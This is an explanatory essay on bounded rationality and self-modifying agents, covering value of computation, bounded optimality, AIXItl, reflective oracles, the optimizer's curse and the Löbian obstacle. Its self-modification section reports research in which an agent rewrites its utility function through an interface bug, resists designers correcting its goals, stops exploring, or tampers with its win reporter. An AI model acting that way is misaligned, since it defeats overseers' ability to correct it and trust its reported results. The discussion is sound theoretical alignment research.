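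An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop thinking too soon. Suppose the first second of thought would change the estimate of the other move from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. Neither result beats the known move, so this second gains nothing by itself. But if the estimate rises to 0.6, another second will show that the move is worth either 1.0 or 0.2. That second raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, a gain of 0.15 after subtracting its cost of 0.05. The agent reaches this point half the time, so the average gain is 0.075. Subtracting 0.05 for the first second leaves the plan with a net value of 0.025, although an agent that judged the first second alone would not have started.

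In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) trace this approach to James Matheson, who borrowed it in 1968 from the theory of the value of information. They also compare it with bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler wins or loses money on every pull, but a chess program gains nothing from winning a simulated game, because only the quality of its final move counts. A rule designed for slot machines may therefore spend too many simulations on the move that already looks best.

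The value of thinking also affects how much an agent should pay for help with it. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives the example of a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Knowing the secret is worth $1,000,000, and the safe's combination has 40 binary digits. On the usual theory, the first 20 digits are worth nothing, because learning them does not change the probability of any secret number. But they reduce the number of combinations to try from $2^{40}$ to $2^{20}$, which at one try per second shortens the search from about 35,000 years to 12 days. Halpern and Pass account for this by having the agent choose an algorithm, with a utility that depends on how long the algorithm runs. They also allow states in which a composite number counts as prime, much like the impossible worlds in logics of knowledge, so that the agent can be unsure whether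 its algorithm is correct.

Conventional software has no comparable way to decide when to stop. An operating system can halt a program that exceeds its time or memory limit, but it does so regardless of what the program was about to achieve. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that such limits are a poor fit for AI agents that generate their own plans, and that the runaway resource consumption of deployed agents is a symptom of this mismatch. Foster wants budgets that tie an agent's resource use to the value of its goal.

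### The cost of deciding whether to think

Working out that a second of thought is worth 0.10 also takes time. If the calculation takes a tenth of a second, the agent loses 0.005 at the same rate, and the calculation is easily worthwhile. If it takes three seconds, the agent loses 0.15 and would have done better to move at once. So the agent should first decide whether to do the calculation, but that decision takes time too, and so on without end. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* calls this the regress problem.

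Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. To examine exactly the right positions, a chess program would have to compare an enormous number of possible searches. In practice, designers end the regress with a fixed rule that takes little computation, such as one for how far ahead a chess program looks, or they do part of the analysis in advance so that the program can quickly estimate the value of a computation. These rules are useful, but there is no reason to think they are the best available.

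One philosophical response is to judge an action by the process that produced it. An agent may then be rational even if a better action was available, as long as it used a good method to decide. This still requires a standard for good methods, and bounded optimality provides one.

### Bounded optimality

An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in a given class of environments. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$ in environments drawn from the class $\mathbf{E}$. The best program is

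$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Time spent thinking, or deciding whether to think, already affects $V$ because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, so the definition has no separate penalty for it. A chess program that searched every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose every game on time and so score badly. At least one program must satisfy the definition, because the machine can run only finitely many. In Russell and Subramanian's example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can run at most $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, so one or more of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess.

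They work out the best program exactly for some very simple agents. Suppose an agent has three ways to choose an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the deadline arrives, it acts on the best result it has. If the deadline is known to be at 8 seconds, the best program uses only the 7-second method and scores 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the first 10 seconds, that program finishes only 30% of the time and scores 0.21. It is better to run the 2-second method and then the 5-second one. The deadline falls between the end of the first and the end of the second half the time, and after both 30% of the time, so the score is

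$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The 5-second method alone also scores 0.25. The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this while running, because the order of the methods is built into the program.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. It could use any of 40 neural networks, and the slower networks were more accurate. When about six letters arrived per minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, without any extra computing power.

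The exact standard is too strict for most interesting programs, so they also define a looser one. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every other program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $V^*$ is the worst result in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is a machine $k$ times as fast as $M$. The program may need a faster machine, but the required speedup does not grow as problems get harder. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they ignore constant factors in an algorithm's running time. This allowance has a similar drawback, since a program could qualify even if $k$ were a trillion.

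Under the looser standard, one program can handle many kinds of deadline. It runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. Suppose a specialised program would have a good answer after $t$ seconds. The general program's first run of at least $t$ seconds takes less than $2t$ seconds, and that run and all the earlier ones take less than $4t$ seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, the general program therefore has an equally good answer by time $t$.

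Someone other than the agent must still find the program. In Russell and Subramanian's theory the designer does this, and $V$ includes neither the designer's time nor the search. They also show how to learn the component methods from experience, but the learning algorithm is outside the agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe this as moving the decision problem up a level, from the agent to its design. This can save work if the designer finds the program once and the agent uses it for millions of decisions. For a single decision in a known situation it saves none, because the best program has the right move written into it and the designer must work out that move.

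A more detailed model of the agent does not remove this problem, because somebody still has to solve the model to find the best policy. The usual model of an agent with partial information assumes that its beliefs correctly combine everything it has observed. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) drops this assumption, so a modeller can describe limited agents more faithfully by representing how they form memories and including the costs of their cognitive resources.

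### AIXI*tl* and its search for proofs

Hutter's AIXI*tl* itself searches for good programs among those with length at most $l$ and computation time at most $t$ per cycle. Hutter first considers applying these limits to AIXI's environment hypotheses while keeping its exhaustive planning. In chess, this agent would be guaranteed to match only players that plan by brute force, which Hutter notes are very poor if they have to move in a reasonable time.

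AIXI*tl* therefore runs complete agent programs and chooses among their suggested actions. In each cycle, a program outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXI*tl* admits a program only if there is a proof that, in every possible history, its rating is no higher than its true expected reward under AIXI's weighting of environments. Without this requirement, a bad program could win by always outputting the highest rating.

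Before it starts acting, AIXI*tl* generates every string of symbols up to a fixed length $l_P$ and checks whether the string is such a proof. It keeps the programs for which it finds one, provided they are short enough. In each cycle it runs all of them for up to $t$ steps, takes the action with the highest rating, receives the next input and repeats. (The Gödel machine also searches for proofs, but uses them to justify changes to its own code.)

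Hutter proves that AIXI*tl* is at least as good as every program within these limits, in the sense that its own rating is always at least as high. Each rating is a proven lower bound on expected reward, so a program can be much better than its rating. For example, an excellent chess program might have no short proof that it plays well, and it would have to give itself a low rating or be excluded. AIXI*tl* could then choose a worse program with a higher proven rating. It may also switch programs in the middle of a task, so that one program has to finish another's strategy. Hutter compares this to taking over another player's chess game.

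AIXI*tl* takes exponential time. Its initial search takes about $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes about $2^l \cdot t$. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. If each took a microsecond to run, one cycle would last about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years. The search for proofs would take far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. AIXI*tl* is computable, but it is not the best agent for its own machine, because it needs $2^l$ times as much computation as the programs it is guaranteed to match.

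### Agents that have to predict each other

Predicting other agents can also require endless computation. If two agents each predict the other by running its program, each simulation contains another simulation, and neither finishes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors between players who want to win and can predict each other better than chance. If one player correctly predicts rock and plays paper, the other should have predicted that and played scissors.

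Reflective oracles solve this problem of self-reference. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. The program in question can consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), the oracle may answer randomly when the probability is exactly $p$. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, without contradiction. The paper proves that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently. The random answers have much the same role as the continuity rule in logical induction, which prevents traders from reacting to an exact threshold.

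With a reflective oracle, a version of AIXI can include agents of its own kind among its hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) presents strategies that, even if the players do not know the game at first, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do much better by changing strategy alone. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) models agents that learn in each other's presence, using reflective oracles and a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

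The agents in these results have no limit on how long they think. The 2025 strategies are only limit computable, so there may never be a way to tell when a program that approximates them has reached the right answer. The agents also face no penalty for using the oracle or acting at random.

Halpern and Pass describe a game that has no equilibrium because computation lowers the players' scores. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses a program. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A program that always makes the same move lowers its player's score by 1, and a program that randomises lowers it by 2. In the ordinary game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. With these deductions, both would then expect −2. Either player could raise this to −1 by always playing rock, which still breaks even on average before the deduction.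 But the other player could then switch to paper and win every time, the first player could answer with scissors, and so on.

Halpern and Pass prove that equilibria do exist under certain conditions, for example if randomising is free. Like bounded optimality, their theory leaves out the computation needed to find the best program. They acknowledge this, and intend the theory for players who already know from experience how the available programs behave.

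### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues try to build this learning into the agent. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and estimates its reward. AIXI*tl* requires a proof that a program never overestimates its reward, whereas this agent tests a program's estimates by following its recommendations.

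The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. Let $e_t$ be its estimate and $r_t$ its reward in round $t$. The first condition is that it does not overestimate on average in the long run, so that for any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t) \le \varepsilon$$

for all large enough $T$. The second concerns each hypothesis in a chosen class, such as all programs that run within a certain time. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it, and the tests must justify rejecting it. If $h_t$ is the promised reward and $M$ is the set of rounds in which the agent tests the hypothesis, the record

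$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. For example, if a hypothesis always promises 0.9 and its advice earns 0.5 on average, its record after 100 tests is about −40.

Suppose that in each round $t$ an agent chooses between a certain payment $x_t$ and a ticket that pays the binary digit of pi in position $2^t$. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly $x_t$. The payment always matches this promise, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, the ticket pays about 0.5 on average in the tests, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for every promise below one half.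 Since the agent must not overestimate in the long run, it has to earn at least the larger of $x_t$ and one half on average. To do so, it must take the ticket when $x_t$ is below one half and the payment when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent learns this natural way to bet without calculating any of the digits.

The criterion also deals with some decisions where omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose the first option pays one half for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that always takes the better option would know its choice in advance, but whichever option it chose, the other would be better. The inductive agent avoids this because it does not need to know what an option it didn't take would have paid. The second option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the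 agent learns to take the first almost always.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder decides the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and can no longer win. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance every round, so it can eventually bid again. One possible allowance for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$ is $1/(n\,i^2)$. Its sum over all rounds is infinite for each hypothesis, while the total paid out per round shrinks to zero.

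The agent needs little extra computation compared with AIXI*tl*. It considers only a few hypotheses at first and can add more arbitrarily slowly, so its running time need grow only slightly faster than theirs. But it cannot run within the same time limit as the hypotheses it covers. If it could, one of them could calculate the agent's choice in each round, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, even though it would often promise more than the agent's estimate.

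Like logical inductors, these agents are guaranteed to do well only eventually, and that can take a very long time. With the allowance above, the agent's average overestimate after 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.012. But if hypothesis number 1,000 has excellent advice and other hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, it can't win until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes until about round $10^{217{,}000}$. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{n}\,i^2)$ reduces the wait to about 60 billion rounds but raises the limit on the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds to about 0.10. Oesterheld and colleagues think no theory could specify how best to use, for example, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem, so they settle for good behaviour in the long run.

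The criterion also leaves open whether two such agents will cooperate in games. They can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But they can instead come arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee with a fixed move.

For an agent that has to decide how much to think, the theory's more serious limits concern time. The theory restricts how long a hypothesis may run, but it does not subtract the cost of running it from the reward. Its criterion also covers only the reward in the current round, so the agent would have no reason to run a long computation that earned nothing in that round but improved every later decision.

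## How does limited reasoning change the case for self-modification?

An agent that can change its own program, or build a successor to take over its work, might do so to get a better reasoner, one that finds better plans from the same information. A logically omniscient agent that thinks for free can gain nothing this way. It already takes the action with the highest expected utility. A successor with the same information, goals and range of actions has to choose from the same list, so

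$$EU(\text{successor's action}) \;\le\; \max_a EU(a) \;=\; EU(\text{agent's own action}).$$

The same holds for plans that cover many steps. A resource-bounded chess player might therefore pay a lot for a stronger chess program, which would be worth nothing to an omniscient player.

A model that assumes logical omniscience cannot represent an agent that makes itself smarter, because none of the changes such an agent might want would improve its reasoning. The agent may still want a camera, which supplies facts that do not follow from what it knows. It may want a stronger arm, which adds to its possible actions, or copies of itself that can work in several places at once. It might also change its program to impress a rival who will read the code.

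### Trusting a successor without predicting it

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that if they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But they knew how the machine searched through possible continuations, and Arbital's *Vingean reflection* argues that this justified their belief that it would play to win.

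The Vingean principle requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without predicting its particular actions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named it in 2013 after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than a human. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the reason for it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A parent that could check what its successor would do in every situation would already know all those actions and could take them itself, so the successor would not be any smarter. The parent might still want the successor to carry out those actions, for example by running a space probe too far away for instructions to arrive in time, but it would not need the successor's judgement.

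The principle concerns agents with limited time. As a reader of Arbital's page objects, a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program on paper, but this would take far too long to be useful during a game. The principle also fails in simple games such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play and a smarter player cannot improve on it.

An observer can be sure of the result of a game while being unsure of every move in it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's next move. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly. A logically omniscient observer could not hold both beliefs, because the probabilities of each move, given the moves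 before it, determine the probabilities for the whole game. A human observer can, because nobody can carry out that calculation.

*Embedded Agency* makes the corresponding point about an agent's own future. If a logically omniscient agent knows that its future self will act rationally, it also knows which policy that self will follow. A resource-bounded agent has to rely on more general facts about a successor, such as its goal and its method of search. How hard this is depends on the successor. Soares and Fallenstein think that existing software-checking methods could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running a whole war would be a different problem, because it would have far more freedom to invent unexpected strategies.

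### When the option to self-modify is harmless

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent would protect its goals from change, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a theorem and found that the argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future.

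In their model, the agent's choice at step $t$ has two parts,

$$a_t = (\breve{a}_t,\, \pi_{t+1}),$$

where $\breve{a}_t$ is an ordinary action in the world and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will make the next choice. The agent leaves itself alone by choosing its current policy again. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next utility function instead. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and a step $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ as much as the current one, so the total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The agent can make any modification at any time. Modifications have no direct effect on utilities or on what the agent expects to observe.

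Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose normal play earns 0.5 per step, the agent would play carelessly after the change and earn 0.1 by the original function, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Whether the agent makes the change depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow afterward.

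| Type of agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Current | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, because it judges the future by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent does not realise that the change will affect its play, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent sees that the change would earn it 0.5 in the current step and very little afterwards, so it keeps its utility function.

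The main theorem concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, is optimal. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the expected utility, by the original utility function, of making choice $a$ after history $h$. Then for every history the agent actually reaches,

$$Q(h,\pi_t(h)) = Q(h,\pi_1(h)),$$

so whatever policy the agent has adopted by step $t$ chooses as well as the first policy would have. The proof uses the assumption that the agent gives every possible observation some probability. If a new policy would choose worse after one of them, adopting it would lower the agent's expected utility, and an optimal agent would not adopt it. This holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. An earlier result by Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself.

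But the two sides of the equation are equal, so the later policies are never better than the first one either. The theorem therefore shows that self-modification is safe for an agent that gains nothing from it. Everitt and colleagues mention that some modifications could help by saving computing time, but their model doesn't count saved time as a benefit to the agent.

"Harmless" here also means harmless by the agent's original utility function. If the designers specified that function wrongly and want to correct it, the agent will resist. If they made the agent explore unfamiliar actions to learn more, it may modify itself to stop, since exploring usually lowers expected utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports who has won.

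### How small errors can grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to this result when the agent is only almost rational. The agent might make choices worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best one, have a utility function that is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, misjudge the probabilities of the next observation by up to $\varepsilon$, or discount the future too steeply. Only the first of these imperfections can make losses grow over time.

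Suppose the policy in charge at step $t$ is expected to lose $\delta$ from then on, compared with the first policy. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's first choice can be worse than the best by no more than $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon$. No agent can lose more than the maximum total utility, so the loss is at most

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

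If $\gamma = 0.99$, the maximum is 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on the loss is then 0.1 at step 1, about 0.27 at step 101 and about 15 at step 501. From step 689 on, the agent could lose everything. If $\gamma = 0.9$ instead, the limit reaches the maximum by step 45.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. With the same numbers, the agent in their example acts perfectly for 688 steps and uselessly ever after, by replacing its policy at each step with the next one in a plan. Judged from step 1, the plan's value is only $100 \times 0.99^{688} \approx 0.099$ below the optimum, so an agent with an error of 0.1 might adopt it. An agent that could not modify itself would do better, assuming its program never errs by more than $\varepsilon$ in any situation it meets. That program would still make a nearly optimal choice at step 689, whereas the self-modifying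 agent would already have replaced it. The comparison depends heavily on this assumption, because a fixed program could also contain a plan to stop acting usefully after 688 steps. Self-modification is dangerous here because one slightly bad choice can remove the program that would have kept later choices nearly optimal.

The other three imperfections do not compound. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function that still optimises perfectly will choose only successors that do as well as it would by the same wrong function, so it never drifts any further. The same argument covers wrong probabilities and wrong discounting. But a loss that does not grow can still be large. An error of 0.01 per step in the utility function costs at most 2 out of 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. For an error of 0.01 in the probabilities, the limit is

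$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} \approx 99.5,$$

and the worst case is at least half of that. An agent could therefore lose most of what it might have achieved through bad predictions, without ever modifying itself.

All these figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every agent to do so badly. They assume that the agent can modify itself without restriction, that nobody can correct it, and that it discounts exponentially over an unlimited future. The discounting matters most. If the agent's designers care about the future only as much as $\gamma$ implies, they lose at most 0.1 in the example. The growth is a problem if they care about the distant future and included discounting only to make planning manageable. It might help if the agent knew how large its errors were, but its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

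The model also limits what the agent can gain, because the agent's first policy is already within $\varepsilon$ of the best and a later one can improve on it by at most $\varepsilon$. An agent with a lot to gain from better reasoning must therefore start with a large $\varepsilon$, which means it could also lose more and lose it sooner. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the limit on the loss reaches 100 by step 231.

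### Choosing among successors by estimate

The agent that stops working at step 689 has no particular reason to adopt such a plan. However, a resource-bounded agent searching for improvements has to estimate how good each possible successor would be, because it cannot work this out exactly. The successor with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the agent has overrated.

Suppose an agent considers ten successors, all with a true value of 0, and estimates each one's value with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but if the agent chooses the successor with the highest estimate, it overestimates that successor's value by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate rises to about 2.51 with a hundred successors and about 3.24 with a thousand.

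Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. By the true value of an option they mean the value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power, so the errors include those that come from logical uncertainty. An omniscient agent that knew all the relevant facts would make no such errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on normal errors or equal true values. Let $c$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is really best, and write $V$ for estimates and $v$ for true values. Then

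$$V_c - v_c \;\ge\; V_c - v_b \;\ge\; V_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because $b$ is at least as good as $c$, and the second because $c$ has the higher estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so on average the chosen option is either overrated or rated correctly.

When all the candidates are equally good, the agent can go wrong only when it compares the winner with the program it already has. Suppose the agent knows from long experience that its present program is worth 0.5, and all ten successors are worse. At least one of them will still look better about 97.5% of the time, and an agent that trusts its estimates will then switch. With a hundred candidates, it would switch about 90% of the time even if its present program were worth 2.

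The effect is weaker when one candidate is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures, in which a faulty simulation had made the effect fade too quickly. In the corrected figures, an agent choosing among three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. When the values are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.07.

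Shared errors also weaken the effect. If an agent misjudges ten variants of one design in the same way, no variant looks better than the others by luck. But the agent may overrate all ten compared with its present program.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious remedy is more testing. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, analyse the choice of the best of $K$ models by their scores on the same $n$ test cases. If the errors are normal and the models are equally good, the winner's average score is too high by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this overestimate takes four times as many tests. To reduce it from 2.51 to 0.25 for a hundred successors, an agent would need to run a hundred tests on each, or 10,000 in all. Retesting only the winner on new cases would take far fewer tests and give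 an unbiased estimate of its performance. However, this does not improve the choice, and the overestimate returns if the agent keeps trying candidates until one passes.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. Suppose the true values of possible successors vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies each estimate by

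$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+1^2} = 0.2.$$

The best of ten estimates averages about 1.72. Shrinkage reduces this to 0.34, which is also the average true value of the chosen successor. With a hundred candidates, the average best estimate rises to 2.80 and the chosen successor's average true value to 0.56. A wider search therefore finds better successors, even though it makes the raw estimates more misleading.

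In this example, the correction shrinks every candidate's estimate by the same proportion, so it changes only what the agent expects from the winner. It can still stop the agent from replacing its own program with a worse one. It also changes the choice among candidates when some estimates are more reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine can be wrong by up to 19 either way, and the highest of them is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the labels picks the box labeled 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. An agent that compares its familiar program with untested ones is in much the same position.

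The correction requires probabilities that may be difficult to get, and Ben-Haim asks where they would come from. *Embedded Agency* adds that the Bayesian calculation often takes too much computation to carry out and can be trusted only if the prior describes the world well enough. An agent that searches hard enough may find designs that look good because its prior is wrong about them. This is a particular problem when the agent evaluates successors smarter than itself, since it has no experience of any.

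Another approach is to use an agent that searches less hard, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted range of options and picks at random from the best-looking fraction $f$ instead of taking the best-looking option. If the average error over the whole range is at most $c$, the agent overrates its choice by at most $c/f$ on average. With $c = 0.1$, this bound is 1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top hundredth. The agent gives up some of the best options to get this bound, and someone has to supply the trusted range and the value of $c$. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers too, so the protection might last for only one modification.

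An agent could also accept a successor only if it can prove, rather than estimate, that the change is an improvement. As long as the proof's assumptions are true, the search cannot select a change that only looks better because of an error. But the proof has to cover actions that the agent cannot predict, and if the successor also acts on proofs from the same axioms, the agent runs into the Löbian obstacle.

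## Why can a proof-based agent not simply trust an equally strong successor?

A proof-based agent takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their model, a parent may build a child only if it can prove that whatever the child does will achieve the goal. By the Vingean principle, the parent cannot check the child's actions one by one, so it has to reason from the rule the child uses to choose them.

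Suppose the goal $G$ is that a reactor stays below a certain temperature. The child can insert control rods, open valves or drain the coolant, and it takes an action $b$ only if it has found a proof in PA of $b \to G$. The parent also reasons in PA. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The child, once built, will take some action $b$.
2. The child takes $b$ only if PA proves $b \to G$.
3. Therefore $b \to G$ is true.
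4. The child takes $b$, so $G$ is true.

The parent can get the first two steps from the child's code, and the fourth is elementary. The third passes from "the child proved it" to "it is true", which requires

$$\Box(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

for every action the child might take. Anyone who trusts PA would accept this principle at once. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove it only for actions where it already proves $b \to G$. This is the Löbian obstacle.

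### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is that if PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then PA proves $\varphi$. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- Whenever PA proves a sentence $\varphi$, it also proves $\Box\varphi$.
- PA proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$, because a proof of an implication and a proof of its first part combine into a proof of its second part.
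- PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$, because the reasoning behind the first fact can be carried out inside PA.

Now suppose PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then $\varphi$". PA proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, and then each of the following:

1. $\Box\psi \to \Box(\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, from the definition of $\psi$ and the first two facts.
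2. $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$, by the second fact again.
3. $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, because $\Box\psi$ implies $\Box\Box\psi$.
4. $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, by the assumption that $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
5. $\psi$, because line 4 is what $\psi$ amounts to.
6. $\Box\psi$, by the first fact.
7. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

Löb's theorem applies even to statements that PA can disprove. PA proves that $2^{67}-1$ is composite, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it has no proof that the number is prime. If it could, it would also prove "if PA proves that $2^{67}-1$ is prime, then it is prime", because the first part would be provably false. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the number is prime, which contradicts its proof that the number is composite.

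In the reactor example, PA can prove the principle of trust about draining the coolant only if it proves that the reactor stays safe when the child drains the coolant. If PA did prove this, the child could find the same proof and drain the coolant. The parent could instead limit the child to actions the parent has already proved safe, but that would violate the Vingean principle.

### Successors with weaker axioms

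The parent can trust the child if the parent has stronger axioms. Let PA+1 be PA together with every sentence of the form "if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". Let PA+2 add the same principle for PA+1, and PA+3 the same principle for PA+2. A parent that uses PA+3 can trust a child that uses PA+2, because the parent's axioms include every sentence of the form "if PA+2 proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". That child can build a grandchild that uses PA+1, and the grandchild can build an agent that uses PA. The last agent cannot approve another agent that uses PA, although it could approve one that uses only part of PA.

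Every generation can prove less than its parent, which is a strange result for an agent that modifies itself to become a better reasoner. The child may be faster or search more cleverly, but it can never prove some of its parent's theorems. Starting with a stronger theory only prolongs the descent to PA. An agent that began with PA+1,000 and replaced itself once a minute would reach PA in less than 17 hours. An agent could also use all the theories PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on at once. It could then trust a child that used any one of them, but it would have to choose one, and later generations would descend from that theory to PA.

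### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present two constructions in which the chain of successors never ends and none of them falls below a given strength. One is Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a symbol $\kappa$ that stands for an unspecified whole number. Call the new theory $T$, and let $\varphi(\kappa)$ be any sentence that may mention $\kappa$. The additional axioms are

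$$\big(\kappa > 0 \,\wedge\, \Box_T\,\varphi(\kappa)\big) \to \varphi(\kappa - 1),$$

where $\Box_T$ means "$T$ proves". When $T$ proves something about $\kappa$, an agent that uses $T$ can therefore conclude the same thing about $\kappa-1$.

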